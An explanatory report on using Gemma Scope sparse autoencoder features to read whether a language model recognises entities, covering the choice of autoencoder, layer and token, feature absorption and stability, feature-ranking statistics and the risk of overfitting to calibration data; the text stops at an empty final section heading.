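# Reading what a language model knows from sparse autoencoder features: selection, scoring and overfitting

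## What a sparse autoencoder readout is and what it claims to measure

A sparse autoencoder readout estimates something about a language model, such as whether it holds any facts about a given person, from the model's internal activity instead of the text it produces. That activity is a long list of unlabeled numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate neural network that re-expresses the list as a small number of active features out of many thousands. The readout takes the few features that best track the property of interest and combines them into one number. Researchers want this number because a model can write equally fluent, confident prose about a real athlete and an invented one, but its internal activity may differ between the two.

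### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector. Each layer adds its output to that vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the stream holds 2,304 numbers per token and runs through 26 layers (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026, *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*). *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. If early layers detect that a name is familiar and later layers use that information, the stream should therefore contain some trace of it.

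Finding the trace is hard because single entries of the vector rarely mean anything by themselves. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual explanation, which is superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a combination of neurons, and any one neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Talking Heads*, an analysis of two language models, found a mechanism that fits this explanation, in which the models wrote information into small subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read it from there.

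### The autoencoder

Let x be the residual-stream vector at one token, with n entries. An encoder turns x into M feature activations, where M is much larger than n, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each feature has one row of the encoder matrix and one column of the decoder matrix. The row sets the direction along which x is measured, and the column is what the feature contributes to the rebuilt vector. The function σ sets negative values and most positive ones to zero, so every activation is either zero or positive. The narrowest autoencoders in Gemma Scope, an open collection trained on the Gemma 2 models, have 16,384 features, about seven for each dimension of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream.

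Training minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second is λ times the number of active features. When λ is low, the reconstruction of x is good but the list of active features is too long to read. Raising λ shortens the list and makes the reconstruction worse. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) notes that this tradeoff typically holds for a given training method and total number of features. A readout uses only the features, so it misses any information in x that they leave out.

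In Gemma Scope, σ is a function called JumpReLU, which uses a separate learned threshold θ for each feature. If the encoder's raw value for the feature is above θ, it passes through unchanged; otherwise the activation is zero. With θ = 2, a raw value of 3 stays 3 and a raw value of 1.5 becomes 0. The older ReLU function sets only negative values to zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that this works badly because a feature's raw value is often slightly positive when its concept is absent, and ReLU keeps these false positives. Shifting all the raw values down would remove them, but it would also shrink every genuine activation. JumpReLU's threshold can remove them without shrinking the values above it. However, a feature just below its threshold gets the same activation, zero, as one far below it.

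Training uses ordinary text without labels, so nothing guarantees that a single hidden unit will stand for basketball or for recognition. For this reason, Lieberum and colleagues call the hidden units "latents" and reserve "feature" for the concepts that the language model is thought to use. Earlier papers used "feature" for both. In this report, "feature" always means a hidden unit, whatever it tracks.

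### From a prompt to a score

Does Gemma 2 2B recognise a particular basketball player? Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, use prompts such as "When was the player LeBron James born?" alongside the same question about Wilson Brown, whom they made up. A readout for this question starts by running the model on the prompt. At one chosen layer, the researcher copies out the residual-stream vector at the last token of the name, the first position where the model has the whole name to work with. The encoder converts that vector into 16,384 activations, nearly all of them zero. The researcher keeps k of these, the same k features for every prompt, puts them on a common scale and combines them. One simple way is to divide each activation by a constant c, its typical size when active, and take the average:

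$$S(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in I} \frac{f_i(x)}{c_i}$$

Here I is the set of selected features and S is the support score. If S exceeds a threshold, the readout returns "recognised".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that k = 3, the constants are 10, 5 and 3, and all three features tend to fire on familiar names. For LeBron James the activations are 12, 0 and 4.5. Dividing them by the constants gives 1.2, 0 and 1.5, which average to a score of 0.9. For Wilson Brown the activations are 0, 0 and 1.5, which give a score of about 0.17. Any threshold between the two scores separates the two men. The autoencoder supplies only the activations. The researcher has to choose the layer, the token, the set I, the constants and the threshold, mostly with the help of labelled examples.

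Sparse autoencoder readouts are closely related to k-sparse probes, which *A is for Absorption* (2024) defines as linear classifiers trained on the k best neurons or features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this method to sentiment, topic and emotion labels, with 1, 20 or 100 features.

"Top-k" has two meanings in this field. Top-k selection uses labelled data to choose k features once, then holds them fixed. A TopK autoencoder, the design in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), keeps the k largest activations on each token and zeroes the others, so the active features change from token to token. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026) tries both approaches as inputs to a topic detector, using either a fixed set of 150 features per layer, fitted on training data, or the 150 strongest features on the current token.

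The distinction also affects computation, because whether a feature stays active in a TopK autoencoder depends on how strong all the others are. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes replacing TopK with JumpReLU after training, which allows each feature to be computed independently. A readout with twenty JumpReLU features then needs only twenty of the encoder's roughly sixteen thousand rows.

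### What the label means

Researchers have not agreed on what it means for a language model to know something. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) finds no clear definition of the kind of knowledge these models might acquire, and no clear conditions for saying that they have it. In practice, the rule used to assign the labels serves as the definition.

The most direct rule for deciding whether a model knows something is to ask it a question and mark the answer. This doesn't work if the model refuses to answer. When Ferrando and colleagues compared correct with mistaken answers in an older chat model, Gemma 2B IT, they had to leave out basketball players because the model refused almost every question about them. A correct answer may also be a lucky guess or depend on the wording. *Inside-Out* (2025) proposes a stricter test, in which a model fully knows a fact when it scores every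 correct answer above every plausible wrong one, however the question is phrased.

In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show how much wording can affect whether a model answers correctly. They took items the model had answered correctly and changed the phrasing, format, context or language. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 83.8% of the new versions correctly where its internal representation of the item had stayed stable across other changes, and 66.3% where it had not. About a third of the answers in the less stable group were therefore wrong, on items that would have been labelled as known if the model had been asked only once. The paper calls this stability "support". It is measured without an autoencoder and is unrelated to a support score.

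Recognition of an entity is a looser notion. Ferrando and colleagues asked the model for several attributes of each entity. For a player, these were birthplace, birth date and teams. They counted a player as known if the model got at least two right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They acknowledge that the model might guess some attributes of a player it doesn't know, or get the chosen attributes wrong for a player it has other facts about. Discarding the players in between also makes the task easier than real use, where the model partly remembers many players.

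Galeone and colleagues instead separated real entities from invented ones, such as the country of Norlandia. That label is cleaner, but it measures something different, because the model may have no information about a real entity such as an obscure reserve player from the 1950s.

A researcher can also label statements instead of entities, marking "LeBron James plays basketball" as true and "LeBron James plays chess for a living" as false, and look for a difference in the model's activations. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports evidence that sufficiently large language models represent the truth of such statements along linear directions. The label depends only on whether the statement is true, so a true statement about a player absent from the training data gets the same label as one about LeBron James.

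A test of a readout only compares it with the labels, so it cannot show that the readout is more accurate than they are. If one label in ten is wrong at random, a readout that is right about every player would agree with 90% of the labels, the same score that a readout with real mistakes could get against perfect labels. Systematic label errors are worse because they can affect which features are selected. If the marking rule credits the model for guessing common birthplaces, the selected features may well track guessable birthplaces.

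### Calibration data, test data and AUROC

The labelled examples must be split into two sets with no overlap. A researcher uses the calibration data to choose features and fit every constant in the readout, and uses the test data only to evaluate the finished readout. Ferrando and colleagues split their entities into 50% for training, 10% for validation and 40% for testing. Their training and validation sets together count as calibration data here.

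"Calibration" has an unrelated meaning in forecasting, where a forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Fitting a readout on calibration data does not make its scores calibrated in this sense, so the score of 0.9 for LeBron James above is not a 90% probability.

The usual measure of a readout on test data is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, define it in words: the likelihood that the classifier ranks a positive example above a negative one. With ties counting half,

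$$\text{AUROC} = P(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S^+ = S^-)$$

where S⁺ is the score of a random positive example and S⁻ that of a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If three known players score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and two unknown players score 0.4 and 0.17, five of the six possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83. No threshold enters the calculation, so a high AUROC leaves open where to put one.

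The half-credit for ties matters more for sparse features than for most classifiers, because many of their activations are exactly zero. Galeone and colleagues report a Gemma Scope feature that fires on 88% of invented entities and on none of the real ones. The remaining 12% tie with the real ones at zero, so the AUROC is 0.88 + 0.12/2 = 0.94.

### Why use features at all

The obvious alternative to a readout is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on the residual-stream vector. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced probes to study what each layer of a network contains. A probe on Gemma 2 2B learns 2,304 weights and a constant, and can use any direction in the space, while a readout is limited to the autoencoder's fixed set of directions.

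Accuracy is a poor reason to accept that restriction, because Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent gain across 113 datasets from adding feature-based probes to a set of ordinary methods. They do grant that a person can interpret the features. A readout may use only three or twenty features, and a researcher can look up the texts on which each one fires. Many have published descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website. Shu and colleagues explain that such descriptions commonly start from the passages that activate a feature most strongly. A person or a language model then summarises what the passages share.

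Inspecting the features can reveal things that a score doesn't show. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks was to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". Of the eight features that differed most between the two classes, one was described as "mentions of living rooms". Another responded to objects and materials related to scientific experiments, which is hard to explain except as an accident of the dataset. A linear probe might have picked up the same accident, but it would have been spread over 2,304 unlabelled weights.

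An autoencoder has tens of thousands of features, so with few labelled examples, some will fit the labels by chance. If the test data influenced the choice of features at all, the reported result partly reflects these chance fits rather than what the model knows.

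## Choosing a Gemma Scope autoencoder, a layer and a token

Before ranking features, a researcher has to choose an autoencoder and a token to read. She can rarely train a large set of autoencoders herself. To produce Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% as much compute as it took to train GPT-3, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. A readout on a Gemma model therefore usually starts from the released collection.

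### What Gemma Scope contains

Gemma Scope covers three sizes of Gemma 2 and three sites in a layer. The first site is the output of attention, which moves information between tokens. The second is the output of the MLP, a feedforward network that processes each token separately. The third is the residual stream after the layer has added both outputs. The collection has more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions that differ only in L0, the average number of features active on a token. Layer numbers start from zero, so layer 12 is the thirteenth.

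| Model | Widths at every layer and all three sites | Further widths, residual stream only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | 16K, 65K | 32K, 131K, 262K and 524K at layer 12; 1M at layers 5, 12 and 19 |
| Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) | 16K, 131K | 32K, 65K, 262K and 524K at layer 20; 1M at layers 9, 20 and 31 |
| Gemma 2 27B (46 layers) | none | 131K at layers 10, 22 and 34 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | none | 16K and 131K at layers 9, 20 and 31 |

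Lieberum and colleagues trained the autoencoders on text from the same distribution as the pretraining data of the first Gemma models, excluding padding and the special start and end tokens. They used 4 billion tokens for the 16K autoencoders, 16 billion for the 1M ones and 8 billion for the rest. Of the kinds of text tested, the autoencoders did worst on a multilingual collection. Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that this is because the training data was mostly English. A readout meant for names in other languages therefore needs to be tested separately.

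Activation vectors differ in length by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. To use the same training settings everywhere, Lieberum and colleagues divided each site's vectors by a constant C that made their average squared length 1. After training they folded C into the weights, so a user can feed in the raw vector x:

$$f(x) = \text{JumpReLU}_{C\theta}\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + C\,b_{\text{enc}} - C\,W_{\text{enc}}\,b_{\text{dec}}\right)$$

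The resulting activations are C times as large as they were during training. C depends on the layer, so activations of 10 at layer 5 and at layer 20 are not equally strong.

In the repository name gemma-scope-9b-it-res, "9b" is the model size, "it" means instruction-tuned (the chat version) and "res" means residual stream. Repositories for the base models have "pt", for pretrained, instead of "it". Within a repository, paths begin with a pattern such as layer_12/width_16k/average_l0_ and end with a number, giving the layer, the number of features and the L0. Lieberum and colleagues set the sparsity penalty λ and measured the resulting L0, so the available values differ from layer to layer. The measured L0 also depends slightly on the text. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page lists an L0 of 80.47 for one layer-12 autoencoder, measured on about 4 million tokens from a different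 public dataset. The same page lists an explained variance of 0.75, so the reconstruction misses a quarter of the variation in the residual stream.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, extended the collection to Gemma 3, at five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Three of their changes matter for a readout:

- Every autoencoder now has a version for the chat model, finetuned on that model's own responses to user prompts.
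- L0 became a target, enforced by a penalty on the squared distance from it. The targets are 10 and 100 at every layer, and 10, 50 and 150 at four selected depths.
- A second penalty discourages features that fire too often. An aggressive version of it eliminated every feature active on more than 10% of tokens. The first Gemma Scope has a cluster of very frequent features, and the mere fact that one of them is active tells a researcher little about a particular name.

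The release also includes models that span several layers, which are mainly useful for tracing computations.

### Why the residual stream

As the table shows, availability is one reason to use the residual stream. The other is that the stream is a running total of what the components so far have added, whereas an attention or MLP output contains only what one component adds, typically a small fraction of that total. A researcher who reads only the MLP output at layer 12 may therefore miss a fact that the model retrieved at layer 9.

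One drawback of the residual stream is that its autoencoder features miss some information the model uses. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced activations with their reconstructions, the model's next-token predictions suffered more at the residual stream than at the other two sites, although the share of variance lost was similar. They conjecture that even small errors matter there because the residual stream is a bottleneck. A readout doesn't replace activations, so it doesn't harm the predictions, but the features it reads still lack that information.

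### Layer

At an early layer, the model may not have computed the property yet. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) studied five chat models that often asked a clarifying question when a request was already clear. They trained linear probes at each layer to detect ambiguous requests. The probes performed at chance at layer 0, improved sharply in the middle layers and then levelled off.

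A second set of probes, which predicted whether the model would ask a question, scored well above chance at layer 0 because the content of the prompt was already readable there. A good score at an early layer may therefore reflect the words in the prompt more than anything the model has computed from them.

A layer that works well in one model won't necessarily work well in another. Zavattari and colleagues looked for the layer at which changing the activations most often changed the model's decision. It was 55% of the way through two of the models they tested and 81% of the way through Gemma 2 2B.

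### Width, L0 and missing features

A wider autoencoder reconstructs the residual stream better at the same L0, and its features tend to fire less often. Part of the reason is feature splitting, in which one feature of a narrow autoencoder becomes several specialised features in a wider one. Splitting can happen at 16K too. *A is for Absorption* describes a layer-0 autoencoder with one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". A readout that keeps only one of them misses about half of the concept. To detect splits, the paper adds one feature at a time to a k-sparse probe and looks for a jump in F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that are detected).

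Feature splitting is mostly harmless if the researcher keeps all the resulting features, but it makes small datasets harder to use. A feature for "recognised basketball player" may fire on fifty calibration examples. If a wider autoencoder splits it by era and position, each new feature may fire on only five.

In the same first-letter task, features from autoencoders with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, and a high L0 had the opposite effect. The best F1 scores came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and 50 to 100 in the later layers. The paper warns against treating these values as optimal, since the results varied by letter. Recognising a person is also a different task from spelling. In tests of feature-based probes on held-out data, width mattered little and a higher L0 helped.

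Changing the width or L0 does not remove feature absorption. For example, one feature at layer 3 appears to detect tokens that start with "s", with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most such tokens but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word fires instead.

The sparsity penalty explains why. The word "short" always starts with s. Representing the word and its first letter separately takes two active features, and each adds λ to the loss. If the decoder column for "short" already includes some of the "starts with s" direction, the autoencoder can produce the same reconstruction with only that feature active. The word-specific feature here was about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with s" direction as the main feature, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. *A is for Absorption* found absorption in every language-model autoencoder it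 tested, including hundreds of public ones.

In a knowledge readout, absorption would be a concern for famous names. If LeBron James has his own feature, it could absorb the general "known player" feature, which would then stay at zero for one of the players the model has learned most about. No study cited here has shown this for entity recognition, but absorption only requires that a specific feature always occurs with a general one. Keeping several features helps if some of them still fire on his name.

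Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training, which is meant to reduce absorption. The method requires the first part of the feature list to reconstruct the vector on its own, then a longer part, and so on, so that general features still activate when more specific ones do.

### How stable the features are

Two autoencoders with the same layer, width and L0 can learn different features if they start training from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained 131K-feature autoencoders on a feedforward network in Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of features were shared across random seeds.

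Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a higher figure. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, and counted two features as the same if their decoder columns had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The two studies differ in model, site and width, so we can't tell from them how many features in a given Gemma Scope autoencoder would reappear after retraining.

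The average combines many features that reappeared in nearly every run with a smaller group that reappeared in almost none. The smaller, unstable group fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44% for the stable group, and was more often about spelling or formatting. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones. But Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features, taken together, covered much the same region of the residual stream in each run, although the autoencoders divided that region differently.

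So two readouts could select completely different features and still measure the same thing. A convincing description of one selected feature is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that feature as a unit. McDougall and colleagues released autoencoders trained with extra random seeds for some Gemma 3 configurations, so a researcher can repeat the whole selection on a second autoencoder. If the score stays about the same but the selected features change, the score deserves more trust than the feature descriptions.

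The set of active features also changes with the wording, even in a single autoencoder. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) gave Gemma 3 270M short sentences about an object, such as a shovel, and then added adjectives, as in "yellow shovel". Typically 20% to 60% of the features active on the noun switched off. Some of these had been active in earlier layers, and around 80% of those had raw values near zero at the noun, not strongly negative ones, so small changes in the vector were enough to turn them off. This can affect a readout that depends on one feature or whose calibration prompts are worded differently from its test prompts.

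### Base autoencoders on chat models

All the Gemma 2 2B autoencoders were trained on the base model, which only continues text. Researchers often want to study the chat model because it answers questions, so they need to know whether the autoencoders also work on that model.

Autoencoders trained on the base model mostly seem to work on the chat model for ordinary text. Lieberum and colleagues generated 1,024 responses with the 9B chat model and replaced its activations with autoencoder reconstructions. The base autoencoders raised the prediction loss only slightly more than autoencoders trained on the chat model did, but the gap was larger in the share of variance left unexplained. They guess that chat training mostly reweights existing features and adds some new ones that have little effect on the next token. A readout could need those new features, so unexplained variance is a safer guide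 than prediction loss.

Formatting tokens can be harder to reconstruct than content tokens. A chat prompt ends with markers that open the model's turn, so a readout at the last prompt token uses the activations of a formatting token. Zavattari and colleagues did this with the 2B chat model, using a 16K base autoencoder at layer 21. They report a relative reconstruction error of 0.18 on their activations. A separate diagnostic gave 0.87 on the final formatting token and 0.34 on content tokens.

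It is tempting to read this as an error of 0.18 overall that rises to 0.87 at the end, but the numbers measure different quantities. A relative error compares the reconstruction error with the size of the vector. A variance-normalised error, which is what 0.87 and 0.34 are, compares it with how much the vectors vary around their mean. Common forms of the two are

$$E_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\|x\|_2^2} \qquad\qquad E_{\text{var}} = \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\|x-\bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

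with numerators and denominators averaged over examples, and x̄ the mean vector. Suppose the squared length is 100, the squared distance from the mean is 20 and the squared error is 18. Then the same reconstruction has a relative error of 0.18 and a variance-normalised error of 0.9.

The fair comparison is between 0.87 and 0.34. On the second scale, a score of 1 is no better than always predicting the mean, so 0.87 is poor. But three of the diagnostic's five prompts were identical, which can shrink the variance in the denominator. Zavattari and colleagues had already dropped this measure from their main check because their prompts came in nearly identical pairs. They call the diagnostic "indicative, not a measurement".

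Poor reconstruction also didn't always prevent a good readout. At the final token, ten features matched the near-perfect AUROC of a linear probe in predicting whether the model would ask a question. But fifty features fell well short of the linear probe in detecting whether the request was ambiguous. The features that remain usable despite the mismatch may or may not be the ones needed to read a given property.

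The same study used software that preprocessed the model's weights in a way that changed the residual-stream values, but Gemma Scope expects the raw values. L0 looked normal, and fixing the bug only reduced the variance-normalised error from 8.65 to 8.58, so neither measure would have been enough to detect it. The safest precaution is to check that the software returns unmodified activations before encoding them.

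Where a chat-trained autoencoder exists, it avoids much of this. Lieberum and colleagues trained theirs on all positions except the markers that open the user's turn, so the training data included the formatting just before the model's reply.

### Which token to read

The last token of the entity is suited to testing whether the model recognizes the entity. In "When was the player LeBron James born?", the model has not yet processed "born" when it reaches "James", so it cannot have represented whether it knows his birth date specifically. The last token also differs between examples, so the selection can include features that respond to particular surnames.

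The last prompt token is the natural place to look for signs that the answer will be correct, because the model has processed the whole question and is about to start answering. In a chat prompt this token is always the same, which removes one source of variation between examples. However, an autoencoder trained on the base model may work worst there.

Pooling combines a feature's activations on several tokens, for example all the tokens of a name or of the prompt. Bolik and colleagues counted a feature as active on a word if it fired on any of the word's tokens. A readout could instead take the average or the maximum activation. With an average, a feature that reaches 6 on one token and is inactive on nine others drops to 0.6. A maximum keeps the 6, but it would give longer prompts higher scores because every feature has more chances to fire by accident. A feature that fires on 0.44% of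 tokens, the average for stable features in the GPT-2 study, would fire at least once in 100 tokens about 36% of the time if its firings were independent.

These studies each chose a position to suit their task, and none of them ranks the three on the same one.

### Counting the options

For the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope offers 59 combinations of layer and width: 26 layers at two widths, four more widths at layer 12, and the 1M width at three layers. The full release has over 2,000 autoencoders across just over 400 combinations, an average of about five L0 values each. At that average, Gemma 2 2B has roughly 295 residual-stream autoencoders, and three token positions bring the total to about 885 configurations. For a Gemma 3 model, the four selected depths alone give 144 configurations (4 layers × 4 widths × 3 L0 values × 3 positions), and choosing between the base and chat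 versions doubles that.

General benchmarks give limited help in choosing an autoencoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the same tests five times on one Gemma Scope autoencoder, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. In a standard test that classifies text from a single feature, two autoencoders would have to differ in accuracy by 3.5 percentage points for one run of each to reliably tell them apart. With five features, the required difference was 1.2 points. Using 113 datasets instead of five reduced both figures to under one point. Chanin also trained four similar autoencoder designs from three seeds each, and on several measures a different design scored best for each seed.

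A researcher with a few hundred labelled names has far less data than those benchmarks use. She can fix some choices in advance, such as reading the last token of the name because the question is about recognition. She has to use her calibration data for every choice she makes by comparing scores, and the more configurations she compares, the more likely it is that the best one scored highest by chance.

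## Ranking features on calibration data and choosing how many to keep

After choosing an autoencoder, a layer and a token, a researcher has at least 16,384 features and wants to keep perhaps ten. She runs the model on every calibration example and records how strongly each feature fires. She then scores each feature by how well it tracks the label and keeps the top k. The score can be computed in several ways, and a feature that ranks first under one can rank last under another.

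Positive examples, such as names the model knows, have the property, and negative examples lack it. In the formulas below, μ₊ and μ₋ are a single feature's average activations on the positive and negative examples, σ₊ and σ₋ are the standard deviations, p₊ and p₋ are the shares of examples on which the feature fires, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of examples.

### Comparing average activations

The simplest rule ranks features by the absolute difference between the two averages:

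$$|\mu_+ - \mu_-|$$

Kantamneni and colleagues used this rule on all 113 of their datasets. Because the rule takes an absolute value, it also keeps features that fire more on negative examples. A feature for unfamiliar names is as useful as one for familiar names, provided the readout gives it a negative weight.

Features differ in scale, so the rule may rank a feature with large activations that barely separates the classes above one with small activations that separates them well. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) point this out in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, but they kept the rule because their probes used 1,024 features. They report that Kantamneni and colleagues found that normalising helps below 32 features and that the raw difference is good enough above that. A probe that keeps 1,024 features includes a good feature with small activations despite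 its poor rank, but a readout that keeps only ten may leave it out.

The remedy is to divide by the spread. *NExT-Guard*, a system that checks a model's output for unsafe content as the model writes it, ranks features by a standardised mean difference and keeps the top 32. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, define it as

$$\frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sigma_+ + \sigma_-}$$

where unsafe texts are the positive examples. Multiplying all of a feature's activations by ten leaves this score unchanged. Two older statistics do nearly the same thing. Cohen's d divides the difference by a pooled standard deviation, and the t-statistic divides it by its standard error:

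$$t = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sqrt{\sigma_+^2/n_+ + \sigma_-^2/n_-}}$$

When the classes are the same size, t is d multiplied by a constant, so they rank features in the same order. The F-statistic extends the comparison to three or more classes by dividing the variation between class averages by the variation within classes.

Correlation with the label looks like a different idea but isn't. If a share π of the examples is positive and σ is the feature's standard deviation over all examples, then

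$$r = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sigma}\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

The square root is the same for every feature, so this is again a mean difference divided by a spread. With two classes, the absolute correlation, the F-statistic and the pooled-variance t-statistic rank features identically, so agreement among them is not evidence that a selection is robust. Fang and colleagues report that correlation and mutual information give rankings highly consistent with their own. The agreement with mutual information is more informative, because agreement with correlation was to be expected.

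Dividing by the spread also protects against single outliers. Take a feature that fires on one of 50 positive examples, with an activation of 500, and on none of 50 negative examples. Its mean difference is 500/50 = 10, which might put it near the top. Its standard error is also 10, so t is exactly 1, as it would be whatever the size of that one activation. However, these rules also mark down a feature whose activation varies a lot among known names, even if it is always higher than on any unknown name.

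### Comparing how often features fire

Ferrando and colleagues ignored strength altogether when they looked for entity-recognition features. Their separation score for known entities is the difference in firing frequency:

$$s = p_+ - p_-$$

A feature's separation score, s, is the fraction of known entities it fires on minus the fraction of unknown entities it fires on. It equals 1 if the feature fires on every known entity and no unknown one, and 0 if it fires equally often on both. The score for unknown entities is the same with the sign reversed. If a readout uses only whether the feature is active, its AUROC is (1 + s)/2, so ranking by separation gives the same order as ranking by AUROC. Ranking by separation misses a feature that is active on every name but more strongly on the known ones, because its separation is zero.

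A small invented example shows how far the rules can disagree. There are ten known and ten unknown players:

- Feature A fires on everyone. Its activation is 40 on five known players and 80 on the other five, and 40 on five unknown players and 60 on the other five.
- Feature B has an activation of 4 on nine known players and one unknown player.
- Feature C has an activation of 20 on three known players and never fires on unknown ones.

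| Feature | Mean difference | Standardised difference | Separation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.63 |
| B | 3.2 | 1.33 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| C | 6 | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.65 |

The mean difference ranks the features A, C, B. The standardised difference and the separation score both rank them B, C, A. If she keeps only the top feature, she gets an AUROC of 0.63 on these players with the mean difference and 0.90 with either of the other two.

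### Mutual information and F1

Mutual information measures how much the activation Z reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

$$I(Z;Y) = \sum_{z}\sum_{y} P(z,y)\,\log\frac{P(z,y)}{P(z)\,P(y)}$$

The mutual information between a feature's activation and the label is zero when the two are independent. With logarithms to base 2 and two classes of equal size, it reaches 1 bit when the activation determines the label. It can detect a feature that is moderately active on known names and either inactive or very active on unknown ones, which a comparison of averages can miss. Such a feature is of little use to a readout that adds activations together, because no single weight makes it helpful.

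Mutual information also has no sign, so the researcher needs a second statistic to tell which class a feature favours. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used average activation for this in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, where they looked for features that predict whether a model will follow a document that contradicts what it learned in training.

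Activations are continuous, so estimating their probabilities usually means sorting them into bins. Too many bins make every feature look informative. In the extreme case, each example has its own bin, so the bin determines the label and the estimated mutual information reaches its maximum for every feature.

A researcher can also treat each feature as a complete classifier and rank it by F1, the combination of precision and recall. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, did this to match features of Gemma 2 9B with the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". A feature predicted a tag if it fired on more than a share τ of the tokens in the post, and they kept the best τ out of 19 values between 0.05 and 0.95:

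$$F_1^c = \max_\tau \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + c\,FP + FN}, \qquad c = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

TP, FP and FN count correct detections, false alarms and misses, and π is the share of posts with the tag. The factor c rescales the false alarms to what they would be if a share π₀ of posts had the tag, so that scores for different tags are comparable. Ordinary F1 has c = 1 and tends to be higher for common tags.

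Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001 and found that their results were particularly sensitive to this choice. With a balanced set of known and unknown names, this value would make c equal 999. A feature that detects 90 of 100 known names with one false alarm would then have an ordinary F1 of 0.94 but a corrected F1 of 0.15. A feature that detects only 20 of them with no false alarms scores 0.33 on both, so it ranks higher on corrected F1. That ranking may be right for labelling features, but the first feature would normally be better for a readout. Jørgensen and Hansen also ignored any tag with fewer than 50 posts to reduce noise in the scores, which is a more transferable precaution.

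### Weights from a joint model

All the rules so far score one feature at a time. The alternative is to fit a single linear model to many features and rank them by their weights. With labels y of +1 and −1, logistic regression with an L1 penalty minimises

$$\sum_j \log\left(1+e^{-y_j\left(b+\sum_i w_i f_i(x_j)\right)}\right) + \lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, so fitting the model both selects features and sets their weights. If two features carry the same information, the model tends to keep only one. Kantamneni and colleagues used this model as a second stage, after ranking by mean difference had cut the list to k features, so it could not recover any feature the first stage had dropped.

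Differences in scale also distort a ranking by raw weights. A feature with activations in the hundreds needs only a tiny weight, so the ranking understates its importance. Putting all the features on a common scale before fitting solves this.

*Train on prefill, monitor at decode* offers a fairly clean comparison of three selection rules, because it changed only the rule and always kept 150 features per layer. The task was to label each token of a conversation with one of seven topics. The first rule used no labels and kept the features with the largest total activation. The other two were the F-statistic and the group lasso, a relative of the L1 penalty that removes a feature's weights for all seven topics together. With one of the detectors, test F1 on Gemma 3 4B, averaged over topics, was 87.4% for total activation, 96.4% for the F-statistic and 96.3% for the group lasso. On the smaller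 Gemma 3 1B, all three were between 94% and 97%.

The two rules that used labels differed by at most 0.4 points for every detector and model, so the simpler F-statistic seems good enough in that setting. But that comparison used 7,000 training conversations and kept 150 features per layer. The differences between rules are likely to be larger when a researcher has only 200 names to calibrate on and keeps only ten features.

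### How one study found entity-recognition features

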